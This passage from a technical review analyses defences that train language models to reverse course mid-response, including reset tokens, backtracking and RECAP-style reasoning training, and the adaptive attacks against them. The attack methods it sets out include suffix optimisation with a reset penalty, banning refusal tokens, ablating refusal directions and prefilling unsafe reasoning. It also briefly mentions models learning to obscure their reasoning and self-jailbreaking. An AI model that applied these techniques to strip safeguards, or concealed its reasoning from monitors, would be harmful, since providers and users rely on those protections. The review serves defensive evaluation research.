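The low figures for inserted text come from tests that closely resemble the training data. Sel and colleagues acknowledge that a single model generated both the training and evaluation data for BSAFE. The 100 test cases also have the same structure as the training examples, a helpful beginning followed by a toxic turn.

For RLBF, the overlap is harder to judge because the paper does not explain how the researchers made the test insertions. All ten categories of harm in the benchmark, including hate speech, drugs, health and finance, also appear in the instructions for generating the training violations. If the same instructions produced the test insertions, the 3% to 7% measures how well the model recognises new examples of the kind it was trained on. Insertions by a different model, or by people trying to get specific information, would better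 test what an attacker could achieve.

The instructions also call for subtle violations, such as doubts about a vaccine or a remark that assumes leaders are men. A provider would want to catch these, but someone seeking dangerous technical instructions would insert something quite different, like the first half of a procedure.

Neither study reports whether later insertions are harder to resist. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) found that inserted phrases did more harm the later they appeared, but it tested a diffusion model, which fills in a response over several passes and can use the text on both sides of an insertion.

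## Attacks optimised to prevent the reversal

In most tests so far, the attacker did not try to stop the model from changing course. Attackers will have a reason to try once developers rely on this reversal. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the reset token, designed an attack to prevent it, and Sel and colleagues later repeated the attack on models trained with RLBF.

### Why a defence needs an attacker who knows it

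The case for such tests comes from an older field, the study of small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the developers' own tests of thirteen defences and presented stronger attacks tailored to each.

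*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a developer should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets, such as cryptographic keys, that the defender can easily replace. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. Random testing doesn't help much either, because an attacker will search for a failure that occurs once in a billion tries, and random tests can hardly distinguish a system with such a failure from one that never fails.

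They also listed ways to tell whether an attack is too weak to reveal much about a defence. More computation should eventually stop raising the success rate. An attack that uses the model's gradients should beat one that doesn't, and an attack designed for the defence should beat all others. If it doesn't, a poor attack is a likelier explanation than a good defence.

### How published defences fared

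*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this principle to language models by attacking twelve published defences. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the model processes. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against the most resistant, a filter called PIGuard.

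Nasr and colleagues used four attack methods: gradients, evolutionary search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The human participants succeeded in every scenario they tried. Gradients were the least dependable method, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend the other three.

The search succeeded more often when it had information about the defence. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and compares the two runs. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information.

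None of the twelve defences trains a model to change course. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal representations as it produces harmful text. In Sel and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded against it on only 10.7% of AdvBench requests, whereas Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. A low success rate under GCG can therefore be weak evidence of a defence's robustness.

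GCG optimises only for an agreeable opening, but Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that models often write the opening and then continue harmlessly. This flaw in GCG is especially serious in tests of course reversal, because models trained for it are supposed to turn back after such an opening. The researchers kept GCG's search procedure but guided it with a judge model's scores for the harmfulness of complete responses. This raised the success rate against Circuit Breakers from 2% to 50%.

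Some defences hold up better against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested one that doesn't rely on course reversal. The training aims to make a model process a disguised request much as it would the plain one. An attacker trained from scratch against the original gpt-oss-20b succeeded 94% of the time, while one trained from scratch against the defended version succeeded 1% of the time.

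### The attack on the reset token

Zhang and colleagues' attacker has the model's weights but targets a provider's copy. As with GCG, the attacker searches for a suffix $a$ to add to a request $x$. The suffix has to make a harmful target text $t$ likely and also prevent a reset. The search minimises

$$-\log \pi(t \mid x, a) \; + \; \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\; 5 + \log \pi(\text{reset} \mid x, a, t_{<i})\big).$$

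The first term is the ordinary GCG loss. The second penalises every position in the target where the probability of a reset exceeds $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. A probability of 10% adds 2.7 to the loss, and a probability of 100% adds 5. Below the threshold there is no penalty, so the search can concentrate on the target. With a probability that low, software that always picks the most probable token would practically never pick the reset.

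This loss covers only the target text, so a model could still write the whole target and reset just afterwards. To check for this, the attack has the model write a full response after each search. If the response starts with the target but contains a reset, everything before the reset becomes the new target and the search continues. Suppose an attacker wants the bookshop assistant to reveal an ending and starts with the target "The murderer turns out to be". If the assistant writes "The murderer turns out to be the cook, who" and then resets, the next search has to prevent a reset throughout this longer text.

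The attacker has to lengthen the target because a single reset anywhere discards everything before it. In effect, the model reclassifies its response as safe or unsafe after every token, and the attack has to prevent a reset each time. If a model's alignment is shallow, an ordinary jailbreak only has to get past the opening of the response.

The defender has a larger advantage when the software samples tokens at random instead of picking the most probable one. If the reset has a probability of 5% at each of 200 positions, the response finishes without a reset with probability $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000. Even at the attack's threshold of 0.7%, only about a quarter of such responses would finish without one. But at that threshold, an attacker who can send the same prompt repeatedly would need only about four tries on average.

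### Results on Llama and Gemma

The adaptive attack ran for up to one hour per request on an H100 GPU, about four times the computation of ordinary GCG. Against the baselines, which have no reset token, the attack is ordinary GCG with more computation.

| Model | ASR, ordinary GCG | ASR, adaptive | Reset rate, ordinary GCG | Reset rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, baseline | 62.5% | 73.0% | n/a | n/a |
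| Llama, resets | 16.5% | 21.0% | 69.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemma, baseline | 77.0% | 82.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Gemma, resets | 32.0% | 27.5% | 53.0% | 34.5% |

With the same budget, the attack succeeded about three times as often on the baselines as on the reset models, a gap far too large to be due to chance. These figures are for models with both stages of training. After fine-tuning alone, resets gave no protection. The attack succeeded on 74.0% of requests to Llama and 80.0% of requests to Gemma, slightly more than on the corresponding baselines, and the models reset only 1.5% of the time.

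Zhang and colleagues concluded that resets are hard to optimise away because the model can reset at any token, and that a larger search budget makes little difference. The first claim does not fit the reset rates very well, because the attack nearly halved Llama's rate and cut Gemma's by about a third. However, these reductions hardly helped the attacker.

In both models, more than half of the attack's failures happened without a reset. If the test used 200 requests, as the percentages suggest, Llama reset on 73 and gave harmful responses to 42, so at least 85 responses contained no reset and were still not harmful. For Gemma, the number is at least 76.

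The attack's stopping rule may explain some of these failures. The attack counts a response as a success if it starts with the target and finishes without a reset, whatever else it contains. The search could therefore end on a response that opens agreeably and then refuses in ordinary words. A search using Geisler and colleagues' objective would have continued in such cases, because that objective scores the whole response. Other searches may have run out of time while trying to satisfy both terms of the loss. Either way, these failures are weak evidence that resets are hard to suppress.

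Zhang and colleagues designed the attack assuming that any response after a reset is safe. That would be true if the provider returned a fixed refusal. But in the system they tested, at least a quarter of Llama's resets under AutoDAN led to a harmful response. An attacker could exploit that weakness without preventing the reset.

### Whether the attack found the worst case

The claim that more search makes little difference rests on one comparison between ordinary GCG and the adaptive attack, which differ in both budget and objective. On the baselines, where only the budget changed, the larger budget added 10.5 points for Llama and 5 for Gemma, so ordinary GCG had evidently not reached its limit there. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has converged, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the adaptive attack.

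An hour per request is also a short time for an attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can defeat it by running a cluster of GPUs for a day. Someone who wants one particular set of dangerous instructions could run an attack that long more easily than researchers who have to attack hundreds of requests.

With 200 requests, a measured rate of 21.0% is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 27%, and 27.5% with a true rate of about 22% to 34%, so the apparent improvement over ordinary GCG on Llama and the apparent decline on Gemma could both be noise. Even so, an attacker with more knowledge and four times the computation should have done clearly better.

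The AutoDAN results are the strongest reason to doubt that the adaptive attack came close to the worst case. AutoDAN was not designed to prevent resets, yet it succeeded on 37.0% of requests to Llama and 60.0% of requests to Gemma. On the Gemma baseline, AutoDAN and the adaptive attack each succeeded on 82.0% of requests. Gemma also reset less often under AutoDAN (23.5%) than under the adaptive attack (34.5%), which was designed to prevent resets.

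AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, so its success over the adaptive attack is one of the warning signs that Carlini and colleagues describe. The sign is a little less clear here than for images, because gradients are a poorer guide to choosing words, and because AutoDAN also beat the adaptive attack on the Llama baseline. Either way, an attacker can choose the best method available, so the reset models' worst-case ASRs are at least 37% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues did not try AutoDAN's prompts with an added penalty on resets.

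Optimisers have also improved since 2024. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new search algorithms that succeeded on up to 80% of requests against OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 48% for the best of 33 existing methods. The researchers argue that developers should test defences against at least this kind of automated search.

### RLBF under the same attack

Sel and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' attack to RLBF, using suffixes optimised to suppress its backtrack tokens. The attack succeeded on 4.7% of AdvBench requests and 4.3% of HEx-PHI requests, the same rates as ordinary GCG. Against BSAFE+, the version with fine-tuning only, ordinary GCG had succeeded on 6.6% and 5.7%, and the optimised suffixes changed these rates by at most 0.4 points.

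These rates are much lower than those for the reset models, but the paper describes the test in one sentence and reports neither the search budget nor the share of responses in which the models backtracked. Without that share, the unchanged figures are hard to interpret. If a model is already unlikely to backtrack, the penalty is zero and the adaptive attack becomes ordinary GCG. The attack may have failed to suppress backtracking, or the models may have refused from the start, leaving little to suppress. The models would be safe in both cases, but only the first would show that backtracking can withstand an adaptive attack.

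The baseline for these tests is also uncertain. The instruction-tuned model's GCG success rates (65.6% on AdvBench and 36.5% on HEx-PHI) and its 54.9% rate under varied sampling settings are identical to those Qi and colleagues had published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sel and colleagues' other experiments used Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so either they switched to Llama-2 for these tests or they compared RLBF with figures from a different model.

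The RLBF paper did not test its method against AutoDAN, which was the most successful attack on the reset models, or against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Circuit Breakers looked fairly strong in the same GCG tests but then failed completely against an attacker trained this way. RLBF might do better, but its GCG results are not enough to show whether it would.

### The privileged-token assumption

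All of these results assume that the special tokens are privileged, meaning that an attacker cannot type them or change their probability, even if the attacker knows exactly what they do.

Sel and colleagues measured what happens without this protection. They blocked the backtrack tokens in an RLBF model, apparently the smallest Llama 3 they used, and sent it direct harmful requests:

| Model | ASR |
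|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22% |
| RLBF | 1% |
| RLBF, backtracking blocked in the middle of responses | 7% |
| RLBF, backtracking blocked throughout | 18% |

About three quarters of RLBF's improvement over instruction tuning disappeared when the model could not backtrack. An attacker who controls which tokens the model can output can prevent backtracking without any optimisation.

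Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in which they lowered the reset token's score. The largest reduction divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million, effectively banning it. This doubled Llama's rate of harmful responses to about 3%, which was still below the baseline's 5.2%.

The reset model apparently kept more of its safety than RLBF did because its training had also taught it to refuse from the beginning of a response. But this test used requests with no attack. Llama depended far more on resets when an attacker prefilled the response, resetting 98.9% of the time. An attacker who could both prefill the response and ban the reset token would probably do much better, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

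A provider can enforce the assumption by removing the token from prefills as well as prompts, but people who run open weights control the token themselves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude malicious fine-tuning from their scope.

That makes their attacker somewhat unusual. Someone who has the weights can usually get harmful text from their own copy and has little reason to spend an hour optimising a suffix for the provider's copy. The attack makes more sense if the provider's copy has something the local one lacks, such as access to private data or tools. Otherwise it is mainly useful as a stress test.

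A provider can also make a special token harder to suppress by monitoring its probability instead of waiting for the model to emit it. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to predict a warning token whenever a response was harmful. The software flags a response once the token's probability passes a threshold, which was 0.1% for two of the models and 1% for the third. It also checks any text the user prefilled. The method blocked nearly all prefilling and repeated-sampling attacks.

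The penalty in Zhang and colleagues' attack stops once the probability falls to 0.7%, so an attacker would have to push the probability considerably lower to get past the 0.1% threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test an attack optimised to do this. They also say their method is not meant for open weights, because the user can read a harmful answer whether or not the software flags it.

### Reversal in ordinary words

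A model that changes course in ordinary words has no single token for an attacker to ban. It can apologise, object, point out a danger or change the subject. An attacker using Zhang and colleagues' loss would need to penalise all of these at every position, and could not list them in advance.

The effect of banning refusal words depends on how the model was trained. DeRTa relies heavily on the single word "sorry", so banning that word might weaken it considerably, although the model could still refuse in other words. Recovery examples contain complete refusals with more varied wording, so models trained on them should be less vulnerable.

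*Strategic Deflection* (2025) describes attacks that suppress refusals by lowering the probability of common refusal words during generation. These attacks require control over token probabilities, which some APIs offer. A provider can easily stop users from changing the probability of a reset token, but doing the same for "sorry" or "cannot" would restrict ordinary uses of the setting. Reversal in ordinary words may therefore be easier to suppress through such an API than a protected reset token.

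An attacker can also avoid listing refusal phrases to ban. Geisler and colleagues optimise for the harmfulness of the complete response, and any reversal lowers that score, whatever words the model uses. Varying the wording of refusals therefore protects much better against a word ban than against this kind of optimisation.

With open weights, the attacker can edit the model's internal representations instead. Earlier work found that removing one direction from these representations can stop a model from refusing. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Removing one direction was enough for the smaller models but not for those with 8 billion parameters or more. For these larger models, removing more directions, up to five, made the attack work better. The tests measured ordinary refusals of plain requests, so late reversals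 might be harder or easier to remove.

Xhonneux and colleagues come closest to directly comparing refusals in words with special tokens. They removed the refusal direction from their three models and tested whether the warning token still worked. It did on Llama-3.2-3B, but the attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi-3.5. A special token can therefore keep working after an attacker disables refusals in words by editing the model's representations, even though the token is easier to ban during generation.

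None of the studies of recovery examples, DeRTa or *Course-Correction* described here includes an attack optimised to prevent the late refusal. Qi and colleagues used GCG to attack their recovery-trained model, but they optimised only the likelihood of an agreeable opening. To compare reset tokens properly with refusals in words, researchers would need to train the same model once with each, then attack both versions with the same budget and an objective that scores complete responses.

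## Training reasoning models to overrule unsafe reasoning

Three groups have trained reasoning models to reject unsafe reasoning before answering, using methods called RECAP, AdvChain and Self-ReSET. These differ mainly in where the unsafe reasoning used in training comes from.

### How closely models follow planted reasoning

Peng and colleagues published RECAP in October 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026. They first measured the weakness they wanted to fix by giving the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark to several DeepSeek-distilled models (smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output). They had the models continue from the first 200 words of the least safe model's reasoning, and then, in a separate test, from the first 200 words of the safest model's.

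The table gives safety scores for the final answers:

| Model | No prefill | Reasoning from the 1.5B model | Reasoning from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

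The 32B model lost 37 points and ended up below two smaller models that had started out less safe. Good reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the 1.5B model's score from 14.0% to 51.1%. Only Qwen3-4B did worse with the 32B model's reasoning, presumably because its own reasoning was safer.

Models also became too cautious when they continued a more cautious model's reasoning. The 32B model's helpfulness score on XSTest, the benchmark of innocent questions with alarming wording, fell from 97.2% to 88.0% when the model continued reasoning started by Qwen3-4B. In mathematics, continuing the 1.5B model's reasoning lowered the 32B model's score by only 7 points. The 1.5B model solves 78% of those problems by itself, so most of the openings it supplied were probably sound, and the small drop doesn't necessarily mean models correct themselves better in mathematics.

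Some newer models resist prefilled reasoning better. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found that with harmful reasoning prefilled, an 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model still gave safe final answers to 97.4% of StrongREJECT requests, and gpt-oss-20b to 98.7%. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026), planted reasoning alone had almost no effect on three recent commercial models. But in the FAR.AI study, a reasoning prefill tailored to gpt-oss succeeded on 92.2% of requests, so a model that resists generic planted reasoning may still fail against a tailored prefill.

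### How RECAP works

A fairly safe model rarely begins with unsafe reasoning, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice at recovering. RECAP supplies that practice by prefilling flawed reasoning during training:

1. A weakly aligned model, the distilled Qwen 7B, writes reasoning about each harmful request. Peng and colleagues sample five versions, keep one that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe, and cut it to 500 words. If none is classified as unsafe, they take the one that the classifier considers least likely to be safe.
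2. For harmless requests, a copy of the same model fine-tuned to refuse too much writes over-cautious reasoning.
3. The model in training receives these prefills on half of the safety-related requests and starts its own reasoning on the rest.
4. It writes 16 continuations for each request, each consisting of further reasoning and a final answer.
5. Other models score only the final answers, for safety on harmful requests and for helpfulness on harmless ones.

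The over-cautious prefills keep the model from learning to refuse after every prefill. Instead, the model has to judge whether the reasoning so far suits the request.

Peng and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called DAPO, which compares each continuation with the others for the same request. If continuation $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}.$$

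Training makes a continuation's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the bookshop assistant reasons before answering, and its reasoning has been prefilled with a decision to name the murderer. In four of the 16 continuations, the assistant reconsiders and keeps the secret, which gets a reward of 1. In the other 12, it reveals the secret and gets 0. The four continuations have an advantage of 1.73 each, and the 12 have −0.58 each. If the assistant had revealed the secret in all 16, the rewards would have been equal and DAPO would have discarded the request.

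The updates apply only to tokens after the prefill so, as with recovery examples, the model learns to respond to the unsafe text but not to write it. The model is not shown a recovery to imitate, since any reasoning that leads to a good answer earns the reward.

### Results with planted reasoning

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefills. Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with fine-tuning and with ordinary DAPO training on the same data. For the prefilled tests, they again used 200 words of reasoning from the 1.5B model. The table shows safety scores on StrongREJECT:

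| Training | Llama 8B, plain | Llama 8B, prefilled | Qwen 14B, plain | Qwen 14B, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 68.7% | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 57.5% | 85.4% | 59.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On plain requests, ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen model exactly as safe as RECAP did, but on the prefilled test the RECAP-trained model scored almost 18 points higher. RECAP also left the Llama model more willing to answer innocent questions, with a helpfulness score of 91.9% on XSTest compared with 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. RECAP did not lower mathematics scores.

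Peng and colleagues also trained the Llama model to use a reset token. This version scored 67.5% with planted reasoning, worse than the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token, because they trained the reset version with fine-tuning and preference pairs rather than rewards for its own responses.

Using human judges instead of GPT-4o barely changes these results. Three people rescored 250 responses, including some to jailbreak prompts, and rated 92.8% as safe after RECAP training, compared with 82.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's figures for the same responses were within one percentage point of the human ratings.

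The test prefills resembled the training ones, since both came from small distilled Qwen models. To check whether this mattered, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice, once with prefills from the distilled Qwen 7B and once with prefills from a small Llama model. Both versions scored 99.7% on the prefilled test, compared with 80.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the training evidently doesn't depend on one model's style. A 200-word prefill is still a fairly mild attack compared with writing the whole chain of thought or restarting it.

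A model could pass such tests by noticing that someone else had written the opening. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem in interpreting prefill experiments, because a model that abandons a harmful prefill may have recognised the tampering or may just be reacting to the harm. Peng and colleagues looked at where their model first questioned its reasoning. Only 31.1% of these moments came in the first quarter of the text it wrote after the prefill, and 12.0% came in the last quarter. If the model had been reacting mainly to the change from the prefill to its own text, it would probably have questioned its reasoning sooner.

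### Share, length and source of the prefills

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests with prefills, using the distilled Llama 8B and leaving the harmless requests without any:

| Share prefilled | Safety, planted reasoning | Safety, jailbreak prompts | Helpfulness, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
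| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

Prefilling every harmful request in training gave the best result with planted reasoning, but it lowered safety on jailbreak prompts by 5 points compared with prefilling 75% of them. The jailbreak prompts came from the WildJailbreak benchmark and had no prefill. Peng and colleagues explain that the model never learned to start safe reasoning by itself. RECAP does not train the model on prefilled tokens, so if every harmful request has a prefill, the model is never trained to write the first 500 words of its reasoning about such requests. The problem hardly showed on plain harmful requests, where the safety score was 98.7%, perhaps because their harm is obvious enough for the model to catch later.

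Longer training prefills improved safety up to a point. With planted reasoning, safety rose from 93.0% for 100-word prefills to 98.4% for 500-word prefills, then fell to 97.1% for 700-word prefills. Helpfulness on XSTest also fell at 700 words, from 91.2% to 86.8%.

The source of the prefill had the largest effect. When tested with planted reasoning, the model scored 96.8% after training with unsafe prefills, 82.4% after training without prefills, and 57.8% after training with safe prefills. Training with safe prefills also lowered the score on plain requests to 71.9%, compared with 97.4% after training without prefills. A model trained with safe prefills could earn its reward by continuing the good reasoning it was given, much as a base model continues a refusal that someone else has begun. It therefore did not need to learn to reason safely itself.

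Small differences in these experiments mean little. The two versions trained without prefills differ by 5 points (87.5% and 82.4%), although this may be partly because they were trained on different harmful requests. The gap between 96.5% and 97.4% could easily be noise, but the damage from safe prefills is too large to be noise.

### What a reward for the final answer misses

RECAP's reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a model can earn it by reasoning through something harmful and then declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues retrained two models with RECAP and examined their reasoning. They counted a chain of thought as safe if a classifier found no harm in it, or if the model recognised the harmful intent in at least one sentence and gave it as a reason to stop or change direction.

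After RECAP training, a distilled Qwen3-8B given planted reasoning answered safely 99.4% of the time, which confirms Peng and colleagues' main result. But only 57.8% of its chains of thought were safe, barely more than the 53.4% before training. RECAP improved the distilled Qwen 14B's reasoning more, raising the share of safe chains of thought from 32.9% to 70.9%.

This matters most for models with open weights, where an attacker can read the reasoning.

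Zhou and colleagues' own method, SARA, keeps RECAP's prefills but also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{reasoning}} \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{answer}},$$

where a classifier scores the safety of the reasoning and the answer between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number that come before the model first acts on the harm. If it never does, $k$ equals $N$ and the reasoning earns nothing. This raised the share of safe reasoning on the distilled Qwen3-8B to 75.1%, while the share of safe answers fell slightly, to 97.4%.

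Zhou and colleagues attribute RECAP's gap to its reward. They found that the model's internal states differed more clearly between harmful and harmless requests at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the model has processed a whole chain of thought about the request by the time the answer begins. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. Rewarding only the safety of the reasoning, with everything else unchanged, produced more safe reasoning (64.2%) and just as many safe answers (99.4%).

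Rewarding a model's reasoning could teach it to write a sentence that satisfies the judge but doesn't affect its answer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models under this kind of training pressure learned to obscure their reasoning.

### AdvChain's written temptations

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. They argued that existing safety training shows models only flawless reasoning, so a small error can grow until it determines the answer, a problem they called the snowball effect.

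As evidence that errors grow step by step, the paper reports GPT-4o's ratings of each step of a model's reasoning, from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In chains that began safely and led to a harmful answer, the average rose from below 1.5 to above 4. But selecting chains that start safe and end in harm almost guarantees that the average will rise. Sudden jumps at different points in many chains would also look gradual when averaged, so the result does not show that the errors grow step by step.

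*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that reasoning models often recognised that a request was harmful, then reasoned their way out of that judgement. It calls this failure self-jailbreak.

AdvChain's training examples follow this pattern and add a recovery. For a harmful request, a stronger teacher model takes a safe chain of thought $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and inserts two passages after step $j$:

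$$c_1, \dots, c_j, \; c_{\text{temptation}}, \; c_{\text{correction}}, \; c_{j+1}, \dots, c_n.$$

The temptation starts to justify helping, and the correction explains why that is wrong. The bookshop assistant might reason that it shouldn't name the murderer, then that the customer has probably read the book, and finally that it can't know this and should keep the secret. For harmless requests, the teacher inserts a hesitation, which is an unnecessary worry, and then a passage that dismisses it. The full set has 800 examples with temptations and 200 with hesitations. Raising the share of temptations made models safer, and raising the share of hesitations made them more helpful.

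AdvChain trains the model to reproduce the entire chain, including the temptation, whereas recovery examples and RECAP leave the unsafe text out of the training target. In principle, AdvChain could therefore teach a model to start justifying harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused at once. However, the final answers did not become less safe, and the distilled Qwen 7B's ASR on plain StrongREJECT requests fell from 45.1% to 2.0%.

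For a reasoning prefill test, Zhu and colleagues took 150 requests that the distilled Qwen 7B had refused. A teacher model rewrote the reasoning behind each refusal so that it turned towards helping, and the tested model continued from there. The table compares AdvChain with two methods that fine-tune on safe reasoning:

| Training | ASR, distilled Qwen 7B | ASR, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 30.0% |
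| STAR-1 | 54.7% | 12.7% |
| SafeChain | 44.0% | 14.0% |
| AdvChain | 9.3% | 8.7% |

AdvChain has a large advantage on the distilled Qwen 7B. On Qwen3-4B, 13 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 19 against STAR-1, a difference that could be due to chance. The test also closely matches the training, because both use a teacher model to insert a turn towards compliance into safe reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher may not cover every way reasoning can go wrong.

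### How Self-ReSET collects a model's own errors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, let the model supply its own mistakes. (This is a different team from those behind the reset token and *Any-Depth Alignment*, and the method uses no special token.) Training works as a loop:

1. The model reasons about ordinary training requests, half harmful and half harmless.
2. A streaming guard, a classifier that labels the text after every token, looks for the point where the reasoning becomes unsafe. Two consecutive tokens must be flagged for the reasoning to count.
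3. The software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores the part before the cut, along with the request. It keeps the latest 256 of these prefixes and discards older ones.
4. The model continues from stored prefixes whenever there are any, and from plain requests otherwise.
5. A continuation earns 1 if the final answer is safe, and also helpful if the request was harmless. Otherwise it earns 0.

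The collection gains prefixes from new kinds of mistakes as the model changes. The software never stores a continuation of a stored prefix, so errors don't build on each other.

The model can only practise on errors that the guard detects. Zhang and colleagues checked the guard on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference. When the guard flagged something, it was right 94.2% of the time, but it missed 904 of the unsafe pieces, or about a third. The high precision also depended on nearly nine tenths of the sample being unsafe. The published figures imply that the guard flagged about 30% of the safe pieces. False alarms will therefore become more common as the model improves, although a false alarm only gives the model an easier place to start.

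### Recovery rates and unsafe openings of different lengths

Zhang and colleagues trained the distilled Qwen 7B, the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared Self-ReSET with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their own reproduction of RECAP, whose code was not yet public. They trained the two comparison versions for six passes through the data and Self-ReSET for three.

The recovery rate is the share of responses with a safe final answer among those whose reasoning the guard flagged. On two sets of jailbreak prompts, Self-ReSET had a substantially higher recovery rate than the untrained models and both comparison versions, for all three models.

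This measure probably favours safer models. Each version wrote its own reasoning, so the flagged cases differ between versions. If a model seldom reasons unsafely, false alarms make up a larger share of its flagged cases, and a false alarm followed by a safe answer counts as a recovery.

A second test avoids most of this problem by giving the model unsafe reasoning to continue. Zhang and colleagues collected unsafe reasoning about jailbreak prompts and prefilled its first 50 to 750 tokens, or all of it. These are the safety scores:

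| Model and training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 7B, RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 35.8% | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
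| Llama 8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 48.1% | 44.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

Self-ReSET did best in every case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it recovers stably at any depth, which is true of Qwen3-8B but not of the distilled Qwen 7B, whose score fell by almost half. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only 106 to 131 pieces of reasoning, but most of the gaps between Self-ReSET and the other methods are far too large to be due to chance.

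All versions of a model seem to have continued the same pieces of reasoning, and there are about as many pieces as jailbreak prompts on which the untrained model had failed. This also suggests that the reasoning came from the untrained model. If so, the trained versions were recovering from the untrained model's mistakes rather than from mistakes they would make after training.

### Whether fixed prefills miss a model's own mistakes

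The three methods give the model different material to practise on and reward different things:

| | AdvChain | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the unsafe reasoning | A teacher model | A weakly aligned model, before training | The model itself, during training |
| Where the model takes over | Nowhere, as the whole chain is written for it | After 500 words | At the first unsafe point |
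| What training encourages | Copying the whole chain | A highly scored final answer | A final answer that passes |

Zhang and colleagues argue that RECAP is inherently limited because a fixed set of prefills covers only a small fraction of the ways reasoning can go wrong. The trained model's errors differ from those of the model that wrote the prefills, and they change during training. The trained model may therefore learn to recover from the supplied mistakes but not from those caused by a new jailbreak.

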